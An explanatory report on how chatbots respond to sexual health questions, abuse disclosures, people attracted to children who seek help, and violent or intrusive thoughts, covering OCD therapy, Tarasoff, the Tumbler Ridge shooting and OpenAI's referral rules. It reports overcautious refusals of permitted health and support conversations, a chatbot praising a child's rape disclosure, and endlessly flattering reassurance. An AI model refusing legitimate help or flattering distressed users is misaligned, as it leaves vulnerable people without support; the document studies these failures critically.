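Researchers have published very little on how often chatbots refuse safe questions about sexual health. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information sometimes preferred them to health professionals, and frequently made decisions on a chatbot's information alone. A refusal could leave these users with no information, though a wrong answer could be worse. According to the study, it is also unclear how developers' policies classify topics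 such as abortion, which is a crime in some places.

*RELIANCE* (2026) tested three classifiers on reproductive health questions and videos. They flagged different questions for different supposed violations. OpenAI's omni-moderation model labelled "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, although the question is about a baby's kicks. A medical model, medgemma-27B, did best, with few false alarms. The test shows that these classifiers can misread ordinary health questions. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT users are refused as a result, since a flag need not lead to a refusal.

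*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared four chatbot models, using prompts that ranged from explicit requests to educational questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strictest and most consistent, GPT-4o tended to redirect the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed more, up to a limit, and DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. The analysis was qualitative, and the developers have since replaced all four models, so it gives no refusal rate for today's products. But it shows that the same question could get different responses from different chatbots.

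Audits covering sexual violence are just as scarce. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their policies. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse any request that "depicts, describes, or promotes sexual violence in any form", with no exceptions, whatever the framing. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour can be wrong, so this isn't evidence that DeepSeek turns survivors away. But a chatbot that applied the rule as stated would refuse the person who was raped at the party, because their request describes sexual violence.

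### When survivors describe an assault

Some treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) depend on the patient describing the trauma in detail. In prolonged exposure, developed by the psychologist Edna Foa, a patient who was sexually assaulted recounts the memory aloud in the present tense, including what they saw, felt and thought. They repeat the account over several sessions and listen to recordings of it at home. People with PTSD tend to avoid reminders of what happened, which brings temporary relief but keeps them from learning that they can bear the memory. With repetition, the memory usually becomes less overwhelming. The patient may also recall details that change how they judge what happened. Someone who blames themselves for not fighting back might remember how frightened they were, or that they had already said no.

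Survivors can also recover without giving a detailed account. Patricia Resick and colleagues (2008) tested versions of cognitive processing therapy, which examines beliefs such as "it was my fault", with 150 women who had experienced sexual or physical violence. Women whose treatment left out the written account of the trauma did at least as well as those who wrote one. A therapist can therefore choose between methods, and can slow down if the patient is struggling to cope.

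A chatbot can't do this nearly as well, so it has no good reason to press for detail. The World Health Organization's advice on first-line support after sexual violence is a better model. Helpers should listen, ask about the person's needs and concerns, validate what they say, help them stay safe and connect them with further support. The survivor decides how much to tell. A chatbot that follows this advice will still sometimes receive a graphic account, because some people want to tell someone everything at once.

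A filter that goes by words alone may block a survivor's description of abuse as pornography. The risk is greatest for people who were abused in childhood. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a moderation category for text with sexual content involving anyone under 18. It suggests that developers use the results to block content, send it for human review or take action on an account. If a 34-year-old woman writes that her uncle abused her when she was nine, her message could fit the category's description as well as an abuser's would. A developer who blocked every flagged message might cut her off, but a trained reviewer could see that she was asking for help.

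OpenAI's Model Spec does permit non-graphic, factual discussion of child sexual abuse and support for victims. It leaves somewhat unclear how the chatbot should respond if her own account is graphic, but the chatbot can reply without repeating or adding to the sexual detail. It could say that the abuse was her uncle's responsibility, ask whether she is safe now and whether he still has access to children, and offer to help her find a service for survivors.

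Removing the filter wouldn't by itself produce a good reply. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) describes a tester who posed as a child and told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, then said the message showed how much the child cared about connection and that this was "really kind of beautiful". It answered rather than refusing, but it failed to recognize an emergency. Other researchers cited in the paper blame such failures on chatbots' inability to put what users say in context or remember earlier conversations. Newer models are better at both, though few published tests cover this kind of disclosure.

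Developers have started to ask for help with these replies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance on disclosures of child sexual abuse from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Under OpenAI's existing guide, if a child reports that sexual images of them are on the service, the developer should direct the child to organisations that can get the images removed. If a child is in immediate danger, the developer should alert the emergency services and tell the child how to reach them.

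### An adult who wants help not to offend

Suppose the fifth person, who is frightened by what arouses them, is an adult who writes, "I'm attracted to children. I've never touched a child and I never want to. How do I make sure I don't?" This is probably the hardest message in the section to answer, because it is close to the one kind of sexual content that developers ban without exception.

Clinicians distinguish sexual attraction to children from child sexual abuse. Some people with the attraction never abuse a child, and many abusers have no lasting sexual preference for children. A frightened message about such thoughts doesn't always indicate attraction, since obsessive-compulsive disorder can also cause intrusive sexual thoughts about children. A chatbot can't diagnose which applies, but it can ask whether any child is at risk and direct the person to someone who can assess them.

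Several services exist for people who want help before they offend. In Britain, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, runs the Stop It Now helpline for people worried about their own thoughts or behaviour, and for their families. Callers can remain anonymous, although staff will pass on information that identifies a child at risk. Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld offers free, confidential treatment. Its therapists help patients recognise risky situations, cope with stress and loneliness, and question beliefs that excuse abuse. Some patients also take drugs that reduce their sex drive. The treatment aims to prevent abuse and does not promise to remove the attraction to children.

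The evidence that such treatment prevents abuse is weak. Klaus Beier and colleagues (2015) compared 53 men who received the Dunkelfeld treatment with 22 on a waiting list. The treated men improved on several risk factors, such as attitudes that support offending. But the researchers did not assign the men to groups at random, and when Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse (2019) reanalysed the data, they found no statistically significant effect. Many participants had also already offended, so the results are limited evidence about those who had not.

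A Swedish trial provides somewhat better evidence about written conversations. Johanna Lätth and colleagues (2022) recruited 160 anonymous users of child abuse images, mostly through the dark web, and randomly assigned them to online cognitive behavioural therapy or a placebo programme. Therapists supported both groups through written messages. The therapy group reported a larger fall in time spent viewing such images, but the difference was small, and the researchers had to rely on participants' honesty. Although all the participants had already committed an offence, the trial shows that some people will accept online help with this problem if they can stay anonymous.

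Stop It Now has also tried a chatbot. From March 2022, people in Britain who searched the pornography site Pornhub for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning and, in many cases, a simple chatbot that offered to put them in touch with the helpline. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated it over about 18 months and found that searches for such material fell. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for more information about Stop It Now, 490 visits to its website and about 68 calls or online chats with its staff.

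Those numbers are small compared with the millions of searches that triggered a warning, though even a few calls might matter a great deal if they prevent abuse. The evaluation had no randomised comparison group, and Pornhub had made other changes, including an earlier text warning, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole decline. Some people may have searched elsewhere instead. The chatbot also interrupted people who were looking for illegal material, whereas the person in our example has come forward unprompted.

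ChatGPT now uses a similar approach. In November 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences, removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, as Newsroom America reports. Specialist support remains available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and from Joel Scanlan, who helped evaluate the Pornhub chatbot. This response would be wrong for somebody who had asked only for help.

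### Whether the ban should cover the request for help

The ban on sexualising minors has no therapeutic exception, and the person in our example doesn't need one. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) forbids sexual images, stories and roleplay involving minors. The company bans people who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, points out that the ban also covers transformations, such as rewriting or translating text the user supplies, which are allowed for erotica about adults.

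A chatbot can help someone avoid offending without producing sexual content about children. A useful reply would say that sexual contact with a child is always abuse and that an attraction doesn't force anyone to act on it. It would ask whether the person feels close to acting or is currently responsible for a child. It could then suggest immediate precautions, such as not being alone with children, and help the person prepare for a first call to a specialist service. If the person asked for a sexual story about a child as an "outlet", the chatbot would refuse to write it, as a therapist would, and could return to the request for help.

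This reply is safe even though some people will lie about wanting help, because it contains no sexual content and nothing that would help someone reach a child. However, a manipulative user might ask how abusers win children's trust, supposedly to recognise the signs in himself. A chatbot should withhold that sort of operational detail even when the stated reason sounds sincere.

The worry that a chatbot will be too reassuring is harder to answer. An agreeable model might drift from "you are not to blame for the attraction" to assuring the person that they would never hurt anyone, which it has no basis for saying. Over a long conversation, it might also become a comfortable substitute for treatment. The Dunkelfeld and Swedish studies tested programmes with trained therapists, so they don't show whether a general chatbot would avoid these mistakes. They do support a brief, firm conversation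 that directs the person to a specialist. OpenAI already refers developers to Stop It Now for advice on warning messages.

A refusal also carries a risk. People with this attraction often avoid treatment because they fear exposure or a report to the police, so an anonymous question may be the first time they have told anyone. No study shows how many would stop seeking help after a chatbot refused them, or whether any child would come to harm as a result. Even so, extending the ban to their request would protect nobody from the reply described above. A more sensible policy would ban sexual content about minors but allow requests for help, with a rule that puts a child's immediate safety first.

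### Would an adult mode help?

OpenAI has also considered loosening its rules on erotica for adults. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, traces the change to an earlier revision of the Model Spec that reserved the "prohibited" label for sexual content involving minors. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, under the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it put the project on hold indefinitely (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

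OpenAI halted "Adult Mode" partly for technical reasons. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Investors doubted that the profits would justify the damage to the company's reputation. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature. They worried that sexual conversations would deepen unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

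Age checks were another obstacle. The Next Web puts the error rate of OpenAI's age-prediction system at about 10%, while The Decoder reports that it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At The Decoder's rate, the system would let through about 12 million of the 100 million under-age users each week. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, although A Crítica noted that OpenAI had not cancelled it.

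Allowing erotica would do little to help the other four people who wrote that evening. The new mother needs a chatbot that can discuss pain during sex, which ChatGPT's rules already permit. The survivor needs a filter that can distinguish an account of rape from a request for pornography, and a model trained to write erotica might still respond badly to the account. Some sex therapists recommend erotic reading to patients with low desire, so an adult mode might occasionally be useful at PLISSIT's third level, though a therapist can recommend a book instead.

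Moving all frank talk about sex into an adult mode could make things worse. Adults whom the age-prediction system mistook for minors would lose access to health information as well as erotica. So would all teenagers, including one who wanted to know whether what happened at a party was rape. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with sexualised roleplay and explicit content for under-18s, but a chatbot can answer that question directly without either.

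## Violent thoughts: fantasy, obsession and threat

Violent thoughts, like unwanted sexual thoughts, can frighten the people who have them. They can also be a way of venting anger, and occasionally they lead to an attack. People may describe these different kinds of thoughts in almost the same words. "I keep thinking about killing him" could come from an employee whose manager has just humiliated him, a father with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who is terrified of harming his baby son, a woman whose stepfather beat her for years, or a man who has been following his former wife's new partner.

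| Who is writing | How they regard the thought | What a clinician would ask about |
|---|---|---|
| The employee, with an angry fantasy | Satisfying for an evening, perhaps embarrassing later | What happened at work, and whether the anger is fading |
| The father, with an intrusive thought | Horrifying, so he tries to suppress it | What he fears it says about him, and what he does to feel safe |
| The woman, with a wish for revenge | Justified, sometimes comforting | Whether she is still in danger, and whether she plans to see her stepfather |
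| The man, with an intention | Something he means to do | What he has prepared, what has stopped him, and who could protect the other man |

Researchers call the thoughts of the first three people violent ideation. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on the subject, defines violent ideation as thoughts, fantasies or daydreams of harming others, and distinguishes it from threats and plans. The father's thought is also intrusive, which means it is unwanted and distressing and he doesn't wish to act on it.

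These categories are less well established than they appear in the table. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, note that psychologists have mostly studied intrusive thoughts in people with OCD, and "aggressive scripts" (mental rehearsals of violence) in people who have already been violent. Few studies have compared the two directly, so they consider it premature to assume that the two carry very different risks. A fantasy can also turn into a plan. A clinician would therefore ask questions before deciding which kind of thought a person was having, and a chatbot has even more reason to ask because it has less information about the person.

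### How common violent thoughts are

In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported that 68% of the American undergraduates they surveyed had thought about killing someone at least once. The most common trigger was feeling personally threatened. David Buss, a psychologist at the University of Texas, later found higher rates. His book put them at 91% of men and 84% of women, according to Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed as 'bullshit'*. *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005), from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that the study covered 5,000 people, including 375 murderers. Other academics attacked Buss's theory that humans evolved to kill, but the survey figures don't depend on it.

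Thoughts of revenge are common too. *Psychometric properties* cites a study in which 36% of young people in Switzerland had thought at least once about taking violent revenge. It also cites a 32.5% rate of violent ideation among young Americans at high risk of psychosis. That is about half the rate among Kenrick and Sheets's undergraduates, but the surveys measured different things, so we can't conclude that the undergraduates were more violent.

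Nearly everyone has unwanted thoughts of some kind. Radomsky and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries, and 93.6% had experienced at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months. Most of these thoughts were not violent. Doubts were the most common, and sexual, blasphemous and other repugnant thoughts were the least common.

Thoughts of harm are especially common among new parents. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, the plan for a study, reports that between 70% and 100% of new mothers have unwanted thoughts of harm coming to their baby, and as many as half have thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. Acting quickly to protect the child, by closely monitoring the mother or removing the baby, would be justified only if such thoughts predicted violence. Nichole Fairbrother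 and colleagues (2022) found that mothers with thoughts of deliberate harm were no more likely than others to report being aggressive towards their baby; about 3% of each group did. Some mothers may have hidden aggression from the researchers, but the result doesn't support treating the thought itself as a warning.

Even specialists can't reliably identify a disorder from the content of a thought. *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* describes early research by Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva, who found obsessional thoughts in 99 of 124 people outside clinical care. They then gave experienced raters a mixed list of obsessions from patients and non-patients. The raters often failed to recognise the patients' obsessions because the content was so similar. Patients differed in how long, frequent and intense their obsessions were, and in how hard they found them to dismiss. A classifier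 that reads only one message is limited in the same way, because it has the content of the thought but no information about how often the thought returns or what the person does in response.

### Exposure and response prevention

The father with OCD probably responds with many compulsions, which are things a person does to reduce anxiety or prevent a feared event. He might avoid being alone with his son, check on him through the night and ask his wife whether he seems dangerous. The compulsions bring temporary relief, which makes him more likely to repeat them. He also never finds out what would have happened without them.

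Exposure and response prevention, a standard psychological treatment for OCD, breaks this cycle. *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* sets out a 12-session version, which might go like this for the father:

1. The therapist explains how compulsions keep the fear going.
2. The two of them list the situations he fears and rate each from 0 to 10 for distress. Saying "I might hurt him" aloud could be a 3, and looking after his son alone for an evening could be a 9.
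3. He faces one of the easier situations in a session, for up to an hour, without performing any compulsion. He doesn't ask the therapist whether he is a good father.
4. He repeats the exercise at home.
5. He moves up the list, reaching situations rated 6 or 7 from the sixth session and harder ones from the ninth.

The trial attributes this effect to habituation, meaning that anxiety fades when a person stays in the situation. *An Observational Study of OCD Patients Treated With Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* puts more weight on accepting risk. As patients practise tolerating a higher level of threat, they put less effort into preventing it. Its clinicians had previously seen clinically significant improvement in about 80% of the patients they offered treatment, with only about 2% refusing or dropping out. These results are unusually good, and other clinics shouldn't assume they would match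 them.

Some fears can't be faced in real life. The father can spend an evening alone with his son, but he can't carry out the killing he fears, so his therapist may use imaginal exposure. The father writes out the feared scene as if it were happening, including what he dreads most, such as his wife's reaction and his own guilt. He then repeatedly reads it aloud or listens to a recording. *ØCD*, the protocol for a six-session programme to prevent OCD, includes both imaginal and real-life exposure.

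Writing the scene also helps the father test a belief that many people with OCD hold, that thinking about an act makes it more likely or is morally as bad as doing it. When he has read his scene thirty times and his son is unharmed, he has some evidence against that belief. For this reason the scene mustn't have a comforting ending. Adding "but I would never do this" would itself be a compulsion.

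His homework looks to a content filter like a first-person account of a man killing his child. If he asked a chatbot for help, it couldn't check that he had a therapist, but it could still explain the purpose of the exercise and point out where he had slipped in reassurance. It wouldn't need to supply details of how to hurt someone, since the exercise depends on his fear and uncertainty. But a chatbot shouldn't start this treatment on its own initiative, because a therapist chooses the scene after an assessment and easier exposures, and can see when a patient is no longer coping.

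### Refusal and reassurance

Suppose the father writes, "I keep getting images of hurting my baby. What if I do it?" A chatbot with a blanket restriction might reply, "I can't help with content about harming children. If a child is in danger, call the emergency services." He already suspects that an ordinary parent would never have such a thought, and the reply implies that he is as dangerous as he fears. He may conclude that he should avoid his son more carefully and tell nobody else. The studies above did not involve chatbots, so this is an inference, but it follows closely from the treatment's account of what maintains the fear in OCD.

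A chatbot that is willing to answer can do a different kind of harm. It might tell him that he is obviously a loving father who would never hurt his son. He feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether he described the images accurately, and asks again. His wife would eventually get tired of answering or notice the pattern, but the chatbot is available at any hour and will answer the fortieth version of the question as warmly as the first. If he opens a new conversation, it may not know that he has asked before. Most tests for over-refusal would count every one of these replies as a success.

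A better reply would tell him once that unwanted thoughts like this are very common in new parents, and that having one doesn't mean he wants to act on it. It could also ask how he feels about the thought and what he does when it comes. If he asked again, the chatbot could say, "I think you're asking me to make you certain, and that may be keeping this going. Could you leave the question unanswered for now?" It could also help him find a therapist who offers exposure and response prevention.

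The chatbot has to ask about a parent's thoughts of harming their baby because the answer might be alarming. A parent who believes the baby is evil, hears a voice ordering them to act or no longer finds the thoughts upsetting may have a psychotic illness, which needs emergency care. Telling that parent that intrusive thoughts are common would be a serious mistake.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

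The man who follows his former wife's new partner poses a different problem for a therapist, because someone else needs protection. American law on this comes largely from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

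Her parents sued the university. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn a potential victim. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean steps such as warning the victim, calling the police or arranging for the patient to be hospitalized.

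California's legislature later narrowed the circumstances in which therapists must act and clarified what they must do. Under its statute, the patient must have communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is protected from liability. Laws in other states vary, and some allow therapists to break confidentiality without requiring it. Neither an angry fantasy about a manager nor an intrusive thought about a baby would normally meet California's test.

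One of the judges, William Clark, objected in 1976 that the duty would make violence more likely. He expected people who needed treatment to avoid it or hide their violent thoughts, and therapists to protect themselves by having more patients committed. The majority thought the risk to victims outweighed these concerns. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states before and after they introduced such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. That fits Clark's prediction, but the states may have differed in other ways, and homicide figures can't show whether any patient kept quiet because of the law. Clark's objection is a reason to limit the duty to narrow circumstances and to tell patients at the start what those are, as therapists commonly do.

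### Making a threat and posing one

Therapists usually learn about danger from what a patient tells them. Psychologists working with the US Secret Service helped to develop threat assessment in the 1990s. It starts from the observation that many people who make threats pose no danger, while some dangerous people never threaten anyone. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans. Fewer than a tenth had communicated a direct threat to the target or the police.

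School attackers behaved similarly. The Secret Service and the US Department of Education examined 37 attacks between 1974 and 2000 and found that only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly beforehand. But in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. That person was often a friend or classmate, but today an attacker could reveal the same thoughts to a chatbot.

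An assessor looks for signs that someone is moving from thinking about violence towards committing it. The person might have a grievance they can't let go of, a particular target, an interest in the target's movements, or practical preparations. The assessor also asks what might hold the person back, such as a job or a close friend. These questions resemble the ones clinicians ask about suicidal plans and intent, but an assessor doesn't rely on the person's own answers. Teachers, relatives and police records can also provide information.

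Most threats are less serious than they sound. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2004) tested a threat assessment procedure in Virginia schools, where staff classed about 70% of 188 threats as transient, such as an angry remark the student soon took back. The researchers learned of no student carrying out a threat. A chatbot is well placed to notice a possible threat and can ask whether the person meant it, but it can't assess the threat well because it can't speak to their teacher.

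### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher, and about two dozen others were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before it would refer a case to the police. After the police released the attacker's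 name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Staff had disagreed about the decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, she had described violent scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe the messages, so a reader can't tell from it whether the threshold was bad or the reviewers misapplied a reasonable one.

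Bond reports that lawsuits by victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors had played a part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has also sued. No court has yet determined who decided not to alert the police, or why.

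### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that some of this work took place "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have used the new criteria to review accounts it had already banned if it adopted them before the attack.

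The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

OpenAI's public wording has also become firmer. The earlier *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may" tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to telling the police whenever it finds an "imminent and credible risk" that a user will harm someone else. Trained staff first review flagged messages in context and escalate a small number for a fuller investigation. This process depends on having enough reviewers,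 and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new restrictions on what ChatGPT may say, to begin within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will say less about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, including details available on other websites. It will not reconstruct an attack, describe the weapons used or how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about warning signs and about the effects on victims and communities.

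EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will filter more of the practical information about weapons and security systems for users it believes are under 18, even when nothing suggests that they want to hurt anyone. They can still ask how to prevent or calm violence and get help reaching a trusted adult. For adults, the response depends more on context. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) says that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information they could misuse.

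The rule on reconstructions is close to a blanket restriction, but it covers a kind of detail rather than the whole subject of violence. Historians and crime novelists will lose some useful detail. The rule should do little damage to therapeutic conversation, because people who have survived an attack, or are afraid of committing one, can still talk about it.

Another of the October rules will let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. People with OCD about harming others also fixate on this. The father who asks forty times whether he will hurt his son could match the description better than a man who mentions a plan once. Ending the chat would interrupt the father's search for reassurance, but it would also suggest to him that his thoughts were dangerous.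 OpenAI says it is developing these interventions with mental health and violence prevention experts, who will presumably recognise the problem. A good test would include conversations with people who have OCD and count each one that ChatGPT ended as an error.

OpenAI's published test results don't settle this. In May 2026 the company reported that its safety updates had improved safe responses in cases of harm to others by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across several conversations, but it gave no starting rates. The tests simulated high-risk users, and OpenAI checked separately that ordinary chats had not got worse. These results may not cover the father's conversation, which is neither high-risk nor ordinary.

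### Missed threats and false reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The number therefore can't show how many attacks the referrals prevented or how many innocent people the police visited.

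One of the cases OpenAI cited shows how hard it is to tell a fantasy from a threat. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, OpenAI's report may have saved a child's life. But an assessor would need to see the replies, because a message can look very different if it is part of a story or answers a leading question.

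Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes a lower threshold for reporting. He warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose people to needless police investigations. The same standard could then spread to email and other private writing. Geist would instead make companies publish their reporting criteria and the number of reports they make each year. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the underlying problem is self-regulation, because the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product.

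Both concerns are reasonable, but publishing a bad threshold wouldn't improve it. OpenAI now says it would report a case that its old criteria left out. A missed threat can lead to many deaths, while a false report can usually be corrected, although the damage sometimes lasts. A parent with OCD who is visited by the police might temporarily lose contact with their child and never mention the thoughts to anyone again. Other parents who heard about it might also stay silent, which is Clark's objection to *Tarasoff* applied to a much larger group.

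Evidence of intention should therefore decide whether a company reports a user. A company should report someone who appears to mean harm to an identifiable person or group and has begun to prepare, even if they haven't mentioned a date. It shouldn't report a fantasy, an intrusive thought or a wish for revenge alone, however graphic. Many cases will fall between these, and company staff are badly placed to decide them. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes talks between Altman and the AI minister about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to call the police. Such a panel would need strict privacy rules, but it could use threat assessors' skills and would have no commercial interest in the chatbot.

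Closing the account is a poor substitute for that assessment. It may stop ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but it also ends any chance of calming the person down. It may not even keep the person off ChatGPT, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account. Reporting the person to the police doesn't guarantee safety either. Poddar's psychologist called the police, who talked to Poddar and let him go, and Tarasoff still didn't know she was in danger.

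## What a refusal does to a person seeking support

Critics say that a chatbot harms people when it refuses to talk with them about suicide, sex or violence, but they can mean very different things by harm. Someone who writes to a chatbot late at night and is told it can't continue the conversation may feel rejected, or may drop the subject for the night. They may be slower to tell anyone, chatbot or human, the next time they need support. They may also become more likely to injure themselves or die.

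Many people have told researchers that refusals hurt them emotionally, and a few have described giving up or censoring themselves afterwards. A claim that refusals lead to more injuries or deaths would need separate evidence, and nobody appears to have measured this.

### How users and professionals rate refusals

Tang and colleagues carried out the fullest study of these experiences. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, most of them therapists, psychologists or psychiatrists. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users said a chatbot had refused them while they were looking for support.

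Everyone in the survey read short accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Across both groups, people expected the effect to be better over days or longer (4.07) than in the first minutes and hours (3.49).

These averages are all close to neutral, but people disagreed widely, with standard deviations of 1.92 among users and 1.70 among professionals. If we count each person once, the gap between the two groups (0.43) is smaller than its standard error (about 0.5), so chance could easily explain it. The groups also judged different refusals. Users read accounts that matched their own use of chatbots, such as companionship or psychotherapy, while professionals read a random selection.

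The accounts came mainly from complaints. The researchers searched Reddit and the news for the names of chatbots and words such as "refuse", "deny" and "stopped working". They kept 11 news articles and seven posts from 2,791 results and condensed them into seven scenarios. People seldom post about a refusal that suited them, as the researchers acknowledge, so the ratings can't show how often refusals do harm. A more representative selection might well have scored higher. The ratings are also opinions about what a refusal would do to someone, and nobody followed the people in the scenarios to see what it did.

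### Five phases of a refusal

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues concluded that the effect of a refusal depends on what comes before and after it, and they divided the experience into five phases.

| Phase | What users described | What users or professionals suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations form | News stories, friends and earlier good conversations led people to think of the chatbot as a friend or an expert | Explain the limits at the start, as therapists explain when they must break confidentiality |
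| Something triggers the refusal | A man remarked that one drink now made him tired, and the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice | Ask what the person means before refusing, and assess risk in steps |
| The person reads the refusal | Some felt shame, or felt that a company had interrupted | Blame the chatbot's limits and not the person, and let them keep talking |
| The chatbot refers them elsewhere | Advice to see a doctor or take a walk seemed patronising, or ignored a disability | Offer a choice of services that the person can actually reach |
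| The person decides what to do next | Some accepted the refusal, and one switched to another chatbot | Check in later and ask whether they found help |

The first phase helps explain why a single sentence can hurt so much. One man said that when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another felt betrayed even though he knew he had run into a safety rule. The professionals worried more about what people expect of a chatbot than about the refusal. One thought it dangerous for people to expect a chatbot to be their partner, doctor and financial adviser all at once.

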